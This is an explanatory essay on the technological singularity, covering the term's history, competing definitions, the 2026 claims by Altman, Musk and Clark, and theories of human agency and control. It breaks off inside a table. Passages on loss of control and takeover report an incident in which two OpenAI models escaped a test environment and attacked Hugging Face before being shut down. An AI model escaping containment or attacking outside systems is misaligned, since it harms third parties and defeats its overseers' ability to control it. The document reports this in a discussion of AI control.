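# The technological singularity: integration with machines, machine-run abundance and sudden transcendence

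## What "technological singularity" means and where the term came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point or period at which technological change, usually through the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, ends human affairs as people have known them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, however, both said in July 2026 that it had arrived. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) gives one of the loosest definitions, describing it as an event or phase that radically changes human civilization, and perhaps human nature itself, before the middle of the 21st century.

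This loose description leaves open what causes the singularity and what happens afterward, and writers have filled in both differently. Some imagine people merging with machines. Others imagine people living off an economy that machines run, or suddenly finding themselves in a world that ordinary humans can't understand.

### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well. The function 1/x has no value at x = 0, and it grows without limit as x shrinks towards 0 from above. A function can also have a singularity without becoming infinite. The graph of |x|, the distance of x from zero, has a corner at x = 0 where the slope jumps from −1 to 1, so the function has no derivative there. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reproduces a dictionary definition that counts such a point as a singularity.

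Physicists use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give matter an infinite density. Most take the infinity as a sign that the theory fails there. The event horizon surrounds the centre, and no light or other signal can escape from inside it.

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who gave the term its present meaning, borrowed it from mathematics and physics. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) said that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing there need become infinite. In physics, he said, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. Strictly, this difficulty of knowing fits a black hole's event horizon better than its singularity, and writers on the subject switch between the two images. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports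 that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the image of the horizon in the summer of 2026. In his version, someone falling into a black hole crosses the horizon without noticing, but can no longer go back.

The mathematical image has caused confusion because some growth equations do reach infinity at a definite date. A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its size grows exponentially and is finite at every moment. If its growth rate instead equals the square of its size, and it starts at 1, its size at time t is 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. This is called a finite-time singularity. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, complained that people dismiss the technological singularity as unphysical because they think it requires such an infinity. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, he wrote that few if any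 proponents believe in infinite progress. An infinity in a growth model more plausibly means that the model stops applying by that date and something else takes over.

### From an obituary to a bestseller

People worried about increasingly capable machines before the term "technological singularity" existed. The earliest example in Danaylov's collection is from 1847, when the magazine editor R. Thornton worried that calculating machines in schools might one day work out how to fix their own defects. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected machines to surpass human powers soon after they began to think, and to take control at some stage.

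The first recorded use of "singularity" in this sense is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam of his friend. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later writers often attribute it to von Neumann. Ulam wrote it without quotation marks, directly after a line that he does quote from von Neumann.

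"Essential singularity" is a mathematical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value. It is unclear whether Ulam or von Neumann meant it technically. On the next page of the obituary, Ulam describes von Neumann's forecasts of world events as "a sort of analytic continuation" of his knowledge of history, which may hint at the technical sense. Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is already known, and it breaks down at a singular point. But Ulam does not connect the two remarks, and he does not mention intelligent machines in his sentence about the singularity.

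In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". He did not call it a singularity. He opened the paper by declaring that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early, and he did not regard it mainly as a threat.

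Vinge connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he said he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. He wrote there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His concern was partly professional. He argued that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future, and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress and keep the world intelligible.

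The fuller statement came ten years later, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
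2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The interfaces between computers and people become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

All the routes except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his date mainly on the steady improvement of that hardware. He used the term "intelligence amplification" for making people more intelligent through technology. He thought this was probably an easier route than pure artificial intelligence, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

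*The Coming Technological Singularity* explains why greater intelligence would matter so much more than, say, a better engine by comparing humans with other animals. Other animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. They could also create still more intelligent minds, sooner each time, and existing models of the future would then be useless.

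Vinge distinguished his idea of the singularity from the one in the conversation that Ulam recorded. He read von Neumann as speaking of progress so advanced that nobody could know where it led. For Vinge, the cause was the creation of something smarter than a human. Without that, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. "All sorts of apocalyptic visions are floating around, but mine is very narrow", he told an interviewer in Wired's *Singular Visionary*. He was not certain that the event would happen, and in 1993 he described an alternative in which the hardware became very powerful but nothing ever woke up. That world would look like a golden age and also be an end of progress.

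Most people met the idea through the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005. Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that human life is "irreversibly transformed", including the concepts people live by, from business models to death. Vinge had written of a point rather than a period, and had based his definition on superhuman intelligence rather than the pace of change. Kurzweil also describes the aftermath with some confidence, as a merging of people with their technology, which is odd if nobody can see past the singularity. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out this clash in 2007, when he sorted the definitions into three schools (accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion).

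### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Three further terms turn up in nearly every discussion.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* gives a typical version, a system with human-level reasoning in any discipline, including those it wasn't trained for. Other versions set a much higher bar, the level of experts. As Shivam notes in *AI singularity explained*, AGI is usually a milestone on the way to the singularity, not the same event. For example, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively been achieved, but by August he was dismissing talk of the singularity as "made up".

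In 1997 Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A program that only beats everyone at chess does not qualify. He left open what such an intellect is made of (a computer, a network, even cultured brain tissue) and whether it has any experiences. Vinge distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is like ours but much faster, from "strong" superhumanity, which differs in kind. Later discussions often omit this distinction. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would produce any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak sort, but that the strong sort was the better guide to what would follow.

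Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machines to the period after the singularity, and people disagree about how fast it would happen. In 2005, Vinge described a soft takeoff as one that lasts years, so that people might argue about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Vinge saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake. Sandberg also asks where the leap would happen. It could occur inside one machine or small group that pulls away from everybody else, or it could spread across the whole economy.

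### Nine meanings

Definitions of the singularity have diverged, and Sandberg found nine in the literature. The table lists each with one of the proponents he names.

| Meaning | What "singularity" refers to | Proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with the economy and society changing alongside | Ray Kurzweil |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeding up the development of newer technology | Flake |
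| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improving themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good |
| Emergence of superintelligence | The creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, by whatever path | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | The point past which present knowledge cannot foresee the future | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | A shift to new forms of organisation, such as posthumans or AIs succeeding humanity | Valentin Turchin |
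| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection that raises payoffs and instability together, until a crisis | Sornette |
| Inflexion point | The middle of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow | Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress | A rate of progress that becomes infinite in finite time | Almost nobody; Frank Tipler is a possible exception |

These nine meanings are distinct. The inflexion-point view is that growth will slow down after the singularity, which is close to the opposite of what Kurzweil expects. Other meanings are compatible, and Sandberg observes that Vinge's 1993 essay alone uses several. Sandberg complains that writers conflate things that would probably, but not necessarily, happen at the same time.

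Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 that "the singularity is here". Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 477* that he meant AI systems that speed up science and technology overall so much that people struggle to keep up. He quoted Vinge in support, but his sense of the term is closer to accelerating change. A listener could accept everything Clark said and still deny that greater-than-human intelligence was now driving progress, which Vinge's definition requires.

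The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus had taken up the same problem in July, after the announcements by Altman and Musk. As far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the word, so in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* he went through the possible definitions. He argued that technology has not outrun human control, because people can still switch it off. Nor, he argued, have humans merged with AI through devices in the brain, the future has not become opaque, and Good's ultraintelligent machine does not exist. The age of abundance that Musk and others keep promising has not come either, by his account. Clark and Marcus disagree about AI, but a fair part of their disagreement is about what the word has to cover.

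### What drives the change, and what life is like afterwards

Marcus's candidates are of two kinds. Good's machine is a claim about what drives the change, while merging with AI and living in abundance are claims about how people live afterward. Most of Sandberg's nine meanings concern the drivers, the shape of a curve or the limits of foresight. Only the phase transition includes much about the aftermath.

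The first kind of claim can be true without the second. Even if Good was right and machines do design better machines in a runaway loop, it does not follow that people will join with them, that the machines will feed and house everyone, or that the result will be beyond comprehension. The second kind of claim is about what would become of people, and futurist writing offers roughly three pictures of that.

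In the integration view, people join with machine intelligence and so become part of what surpasses present humans. They might do this through implants that connect the brain to computers, or through a computer model of a particular person's brain. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this view.

In the machine-run abundance scenario, people stay separate from the machines, which produce plentiful goods for them and largely manage production. Most things cost so little that nobody has to work or compete for them. The machines need not be superintelligent, and some versions of the scenario don't require AGI.

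In sudden transcendence, knowledge speeds its own growth until a condition abruptly appears that earlier humans can neither follow nor foresee. This picture is defined by the break and leaves open where people end up. It is the least tidy of the three because it also includes a cause and uses the idea of a prediction horizon, but it still describes the state people would be in.

This three-part division draws together ideas scattered across the literature and is not a standard classification. The three ideas do not belong to rival camps, and all of them appear in Vinge's 1993 essay. It describes computer interfaces so intimate that they make their users superhuman, and a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities. Vinge thought the servant a wonderful dream but doubted it would last under competition. The essay also describes a change that throws away all previous rules,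 "perhaps in the blink of an eye".

The futurist David Wood, in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, separates four usages. Singularity University, a Californian training company, applies the word to the disruption of single industries, as when digital photography displaced film. Kurzweil applies it to a disruption of every part of life at once, which also changes human nature. A third group of writers uses it to mean that humans fall to second place behind AIs and depend on them as gorillas now depend on humans. Vinge's usage shares that concern but allows more routes to that outcome and emphasizes what nobody can foresee. Wood's own definition combines several of these usages without describing the life that follows. He defines the singularity as an unprecedented break in history, triggered by AIs more intelligent than humans, that runs its course within about a decade and has outcomes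 practically impossible to predict.

*Three AI Futures* (2025), an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, comes closest to the threefold division. It distinguishes a Merger, a Utopia and Agentic AI. The Merger is integration with machines. The article credits this idea to Kurzweil's 2024 book and treats his 2005 book as a story of machines replacing humanity, which is hard to reconcile with the 2005 book's subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*. The Utopia is S. M. Sohn's version of machine-run abundance, in which automation advances in levels from office assistants to AI-run companies and finally to AI-run government.

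None of the three scenarios corresponds to agentic AI, in which large numbers of AI programs act on their own and interact with one another and with people. It lacks the abrupt break of sudden transcendence, and businesses are already building it for ordinary commercial reasons. According to the article, the Merger and the Utopia are unlikely, and the most worrying possibility is this third future, in which everyday practices such as replacing workers rather than assisting them gradually lead to what it calls an automation singularity.

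## Acceleration, unpredictability and self-improvement: three claims behind the definitions

Yudkowsky (2007) divided thinking about the singularity into three schools, and for each he separated a modest core claim from a strong claim that goes much further.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps speeding up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
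| Event horizon (here, the prediction horizon) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the present | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away, and superintelligence arrives before physical limits stop it | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

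Yudkowsky belongs to one of the schools he describes, so he is not a neutral judge. But his requirement that a school have premises and a conclusion is useful. He rejected the inflexion-point meaning because it only names a moment on a curve and nothing follows from it.

### Accelerating change

Kurzweil's version of the claim is the law of accelerating returns, which he set out in a 2001 essay of that name. Each stage of a technology supplies the tools for making the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new chips, so better computers speed up the making of even better ones. Kurzweil thought biological evolution worked in the same way.

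He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, and concluded that the 21st century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The total is 20,460 years if the first decade runs at twice the starting rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth.

The meaning of a "year of progress" is much less clear. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) lists some of the quantities that different writers say are accelerating, including computations per second per dollar, economic growth, and the rate at which energy flows through a given mass of a star, an animal or a machine. Others use the shrinking gaps between milestones, such as the first vertebrates and the first humans. These quantities don't have to move together. Computing has become enormously cheaper since 1970, yet economic growth in the rich countries has not sped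 up.

The core claim still holds, because it is only that change is faster than it used to be. The strong claim requires a particular curve and a way to derive a date from it. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045. To reach the first date, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second and extrapolated the falling price of computing until a machine that fast cost $1,000. He then judged that researchers would have the software by the end of the 2020s, but the price curve supports only the hardware part of his forecast.

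The main objection to extending such curves is that growth in the real world usually follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off near a ceiling. In the standard equation, a quantity x with a ceiling K grows at the rate r·x·(1 − x/K), where r is a constant. At 1% of its ceiling, x grows at 99% of the rate of a true exponential, and at 10%, it grows at 90% of that rate. Someone with slightly noisy early data therefore can't tell whether the curve is an exponential or an S-curve, let alone where the ceiling lies.

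Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over when the old one levels off. By his count, computing has gone through five technologies (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits), while the overall trend stayed exponential. For that to continue, each successor has to arrive in time and raise the limit on performance by about as large a factor as the one before. Five successes are some evidence that a sixth will come, but they don't guarantee it. Theodore Modis, the inflexion-point theorist, thinks the overall trend is also an S-curve.

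Kurzweil's date of 2029 seemed eccentric in 2005 and no longer does. This counts in his favour, but one accurate date would be weak evidence for a claim about new technologies in general.

### The prediction horizon

Humans have invented all technology so far. Forecasters are human too, so they know roughly what inventors want and what they can work out. Vinge argued that forecasters can no longer rely on this knowledge once something smarter does the inventing. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of this claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, you would have to play chess at its level.

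This claim is roughly right about individual moves, though even a beginner can guess a forced one, but it is wrong about the results of games. An amateur playing Deep Blue can't predict its next move but can predict that it will win. Under the Elo rating system used in chess, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. As the gap in skill widens, the weaker player finds the stronger player's moves harder to predict and the result easier to predict. Yudkowsky himself made this reply in 2008, using Kasparov as the stronger player.

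So people can predict a result without knowing how it will be achieved. But the amateur's forecast depends on knowing that Deep Blue is programmed to win. If its programmers had secretly set it to lose as fast as possible, its skill would make a loss almost certain. Nobody knows what goals a superintelligence would have, or whether there would be one superintelligence or several with conflicting goals. Physics would still allow some predictions (almost any large project needs energy and materials, for example), but most of what people want to know about the future depends on those goals. This leaves a weaker prediction horizon, which comes from not knowing a superior mind's goals and would recede if people could discover or choose them.

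Bostrom has pointed out that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, as the strong claim holds, they would have no reason to try to bring about a good one, since no action would look better than any other. Vinge did not reason as if he believed the strong claim. He doubted that a superhuman servant would stay willing to serve under competition, which is a prediction about the world after the singularity.

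### The intelligence explosion

Good made his argument in a few lines, which Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes. It is short enough to take apart:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
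4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs further premises. A machine could be better than every human engineer and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Good has to assume that an ultraintelligent machine can build a better designer than itself, and that its successor can do the same. He also has to assume that the improvements do not get smaller and the time between them does not get longer.

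The missing premises have some support. If people manage to build an ultraintelligent machine, then at least one level of intelligence will have produced a higher one, and it would be a strange coincidence if the process could go no further. But building the machine would have taken an industry of many thousands of people and decades of earlier work. Good compares his machine with "any man", and a machine that outperforms any one engineer may still be slower than all of them together. Developers could overcome this by running many copies of the machine, if they had enough computers.

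Good also assumed that somebody would build the machine, and he thought this would more likely than not happen in the twentieth century. He expected the machine to be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Yudkowsky's core claim is broader than Good's because it doesn't require a machine that works alone. People with brain-computer interfaces could use their improved minds to design better interfaces. The feedback loop is therefore as compatible with people integrating with machines as with separate machines.

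His strong claim compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average, k, is 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in total, counting itself, and then the process dies out. If k is 0.99, the total is a hundred. If k is above 1, the improvements keep multiplying, at least until they reach physical limits.

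But a k above 1 does not make the process fast. With k at 1.001, the thousandth round of improvements is only about 2.7 times as large as the first. The speed also depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky expects rounds to shrink from the timescale of neurons to that of transistors. This is plausible if a round consists only of thinking, but much less so if it requires a new chip factory.

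### Where the claims agree and where they clash

The core claims are consistent and support one another. If technology is speeding up, tools for improving intelligence will arrive sooner than people expect. Better minds will then speed technology up further. A world shaped by such minds would probably be stranger than one in which people only had better machines.

The strong claims don't fit together in this way. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. The strong prediction horizon rules out any such forecast. The strong intelligence explosion implies that the forecast is far too low, because the curve reflects how fast human engineers work, and they would no longer determine the rate of progress.

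Suppose that superintelligence arrives in 2030 and that chips until then double in power every two years. Extending that curve to 2099 gives 34 or 35 more doublings. If the new designers work a thousand times faster and nothing else holds them up, those doublings take 25 days. Factories and physical limits would certainly hold them up, but there is no reason why the delays should put progress back on exactly the old curve. Progress has stayed on the curve through several changes in how people design computers, which is some evidence that it could do so again, but human minds were in charge through all of those changes.

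The prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict in their strong forms, though less obviously. The claim that the first superhuman minds will quickly build better ones is a prediction about what superhuman minds will do, and under a strong prediction horizon no such prediction is possible.

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* mixes all three schools. It opens with "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but later describes progress as an exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". He is right that exponentials look the same from every point along them, so a smooth exponential has no event horizon and no point where a takeoff starts.

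### Eden's formula

Eden, a computer scientist who co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, thought the differences between the schools were less serious. After several years of collecting arguments for and against the singularity, he concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity happening by the middle of this century include acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The definition in the earlier volume left out superintelligence because the editors thought it was implied.

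Yudkowsky's schools are separate arguments, and a person may accept one and reject the others. Eden's formula, by contrast, requires an event to meet every condition. A fast-growing economy without superintelligence doesn't qualify, and neither does a superintelligence that changes little. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that complexity is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but sees no reason to think this step more important than earlier leaps in cosmic evolution. Eden counts him as an opponent of the singularity because he denies the discontinuity. Good's feedback loop is one way of meeting the conditions, but it isn't one of them, and a superintelligence that people built without such a loop would serve equally well.

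Discontinuity is the weakest part of the formula. Eden uses the word for both a turning point in history and a limit on what people can foresee, but one can occur without the other. Astronomers might predict a large asteroid impact years ahead, and it would still be a turning point. Next spring's weather is unpredictable, but no one expects it to be a turning point. Eden also allows the discontinuity to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, and one that lasts decades is hard to distinguish from acceleration.

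He also divides singularities into those of artificial intelligence, which writers often present as a threat, and those of amplified human intelligence, which they usually present as a triumph. Integration belongs in the second group. Machine-run abundance fits neither, because the machines stay separate from people and the outcome is supposed to be happy.

### Did the singularity begin in 2026?

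Musk's statement is a post on X, "We have entered the Singularity". Pa Rock's Ramble (2026), a personal blog, gives the time as 3 a.m. on 4 January 2026. Electrek (2026) quotes the same words and a second remark that 2026 "is the year of the Singularity". Within days, Musk explained himself a little on the podcast Moonshots. According to LaPresse (2026), he called the singularity a point of no return, like an event horizon, and said that AI was growing exponentially. Marcus's complaint that none of the executives had defined the word is therefore slightly unfair to Musk.

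Musk then wavered on how far the singularity had progressed. On 31 January, in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, he described a social network for AI agents as "just the very early stages of the singularity". On 22 July he again said, "We are in the Singularity".

Altman made the remark in a conversation about start-ups, a nearly 70-minute interview on the podcast Relentless dated 25 July (Morse, 2026, *Sam Altman*). "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said, adding that "this is the moment". Press coverage of the interview includes no definition from him, though Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* reports that he described a gradual move into it. This matches his essay from the year before, in which the singularity "happens bit by bit".

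Both men are probably right under the core claim of accelerating change. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. But on this view technology has been speeding up for thousands of years, so no particular date marks the start of the singularity. Kurzweil's fuller definition does require something new, because human life must be transformed, including people's ideas about business and death. This hasn't happened. Altman concedes in his own essay that people still die of disease and that robots don't yet walk the streets.

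The statements don't meet Vinge's definition, which requires greater-than-human intelligence. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Musk's defence that AI "is already superhuman at many things", but that falls short of Bostrom's "practically every field". Bostrom told reporters in July that current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as they work. The Week quotes his comparison with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter make a similar point in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Developers have released stronger models since then, but none has shown one that greatly exceeds the best people in practically every field. Without superintelligence, the statements also fail Eden's formula, and Altman's smooth curve would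 be hard to reconcile with the discontinuity in any case.

Good's intelligence explosion is a closer call. Its mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, and Shivam argues that this is at least a threshold people can check, since a system is either improving its own successor without human direction or it isn't. By this standard, AI had not reached the threshold in 2026. Axios notes that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make major, fully autonomous contributions to the key stages of training. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own remark, because Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March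 2028. Altman's essay had claimed only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

A defender could still claim that the explosion has started with people in the loop. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and here it would have to be a whole company, including its staff, chips and models. Nobody can check this claim yet, though it isn't absurd, because a chain reaction with k at 0.99 at first looks just like one with k at 1.001, and only the second is an explosion.

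Anthropic made a testable claim of this general kind. In the documents for its share offering, which Zvi quotes in *AI #193*, the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Rodriguez gives the threshold as two years of progress in one. That much acceleration falls well short of a singularity in Vinge's sense.

The prediction horizon is the least helpful of the three claims. Altman invoked its strong form by placing the world past the event horizon, but then contradicted it by forecasting robots that do real-world tasks in 2027 and people who still swim in lakes in the 2030s. Forecasters could slowly test a weaker version by tracking whether their predictions about technology get worse.

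Musk's point of no return is even harder to check. James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman that the singularity had begun, citing a July incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, answered in Quiroz-Gutierrez's report that the models were pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. Shutting down those two models doesn't show whether people could still turn back from AI as a whole. If Bostrom is right that someone who crosses an event horizon notices nothing at the time, Musk could not have known in January that he had crossed one.

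## What human agency and control consist of

In July 2026, Marcus denied that technology had outrun human control because people could still switch it off. But people can have an off switch and still lack other kinds of control. Train passengers can usually pull the emergency brake, but they can't choose where the train goes. To compare the three pictures of life after a singularity, it helps to know which powers people keep in each, and whether losing the others matters if everyone is well looked after.

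### Agency, control and welfare

Human agency is people's capacity to form aims and make choices that affect what happens. Human control is people's power to direct, correct or stop a system, such as a power station or an AI. Welfare is how well people's lives go for them.

The economist Amartya Sen, in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his Dewey Lectures of 1984, treated well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither reducible to the other. One reason is that people often pursue aims that have little to do with their own good. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, gives protecting the environment and the demise of one's enemies as examples. Someone who spends all her savings on a successful campaign has succeeded as an agent, even if she is worse off. Keleher also describes the opposite case, in which a person lives comfortably but has little agency. A woman with a nice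 house, nice clothes and plenty to eat may not be free to choose what she wears or to invite anyone to a meal.

Control doesn't guarantee welfare either. A driver in full command of a car can drive it into a wall. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that a system may be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals.

More control does not always mean more agency. Keleher can send letters great distances because she doesn't have to choose the van, the road and the airport for each one. If she had to, she would have less time for everything else she cares about. Sen calls operating the levers oneself "control freedom". A person has "effective freedom" when other people operate them as she would choose, and do so because she would choose it. Alex gains effective freedom if Bailey bakes a chocolate cake because Alex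 wants one, but not if Bailey meant to bake something else and made the same cake by picking up the wrong mix.

Effective freedom lasts only as long as the people in control are willing to allow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a school of political thought that treats this dependence as the central problem. Its standard example is a group of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom were only the absence of interference, these slaves would have a good deal of it, and a slave who learned to humour the master would become freer still. Republicans find this absurd, because the master could start whipping them at any time. They define freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power, so they would make the slaves freer by reducing the master's power, making him "less of a master", rather than by improving his character.

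Critics reply that republicans are really worried about how secure the slaves are from interference. With human masters, the two views usually recommend the same thing, since no human master is reliably kind. But if engineers could build a machine that was certain to stay benevolent, the critics would have little to object to, while republicans would still want people to be able to overrule or dismiss it.

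The International AI Safety Report 2026 also treats agency and control separately. According to ASIS International, it lists loss of control, in which an AI system operates beyond anyone's control, among the risks from malfunctions. It classes threats to human autonomy as systemic risks, along with effects on jobs, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. People could therefore lose autonomy even to machines that work as intended.

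### Five questions to put to any scenario

"Humans stay in charge" can mean several things, which these questions separate:

1. Who chooses to begin?
2. Who can steer during the change?
3. Who has authority afterwards?
4. Who can leave or reverse it?
5. Who counts as "we"?

The science-fiction writer David Brin, whom Wood quotes in his Transpolitica chapter, sets a demanding condition for a "positive singularity", which is that ordinary people take part voluntarily and nothing is compulsory. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that people or machines will decline to continue or will actively prevent it. But he also expects financial, intellectual and military competition to push developers into ignoring safeguards. In a race, each developer may carry on because the others will, even if all of them would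 prefer to stop together. Developers then choose each step without choosing the outcome, and people outside the race have no say in either.

A person can be "in the loop" without steering anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on, with too little information and too few options to do anything else. They set two conditions for meaningful control. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would act differently if either were different. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation.

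People can do some of the steering in advance. Chalmers suggests giving the first AI systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people can study each generation before allowing the next. He calls this "very far from foolproof". Wood expects that it will probably be too late to react once superintelligence exists. If he is right, people have to do all the steering beforehand.

**Authority** belongs to whoever's decision stands when there is a conflict. That need not be whoever does the work or knows most, since ministers overrule officials who know far more than they do. It is hard to tell who has authority when there is no conflict. An empire that leaves a colony alone for decades still has authority over it if it can resume governing whenever it likes.

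**Leaving and reversing.** One person may be able to stop using a technology even when society as a whole can't. Anyone can sell a car, but a city built around cars would need decades to stop depending on them. Definitions of "loss of control" over AI also differ on reversibility. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some definitions concern the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. A system that escapes its operators for a day before they shut it down meets only the first kind of definition.

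Whether "we will be in control" is true depends on who "we" are. It could be true of humanity's altered descendants but not of anyone living today, just as humanity has far more power over nature than it had in 1800, but nobody who was alive then has any share in it. A group can also be in control when its individual members are not. A million voters may together decide everything in a city, even though each of them has almost no influence on the outcome.

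Chalmers separates how good a future would be for a person and those they care about from how good it would be from a neutral standpoint. Replacing humans with other minds would plausibly be bad in the first sense, but he sees a case for calling it good in the second if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. This makes the fifth question easy to abuse, because anyone who counts the replacements as "we" can describe human extinction as a human success.

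### Chalmers's four places for humans

Chalmers sees four possible places for humans in a world with AI systems more intelligent than any person. He judges these possibilities mainly by human self-interest.

| Place | What it means | Chalmers's verdict | Which of the five questions it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans are left | Obviously undesirable | Authority and reversal: no human has either |
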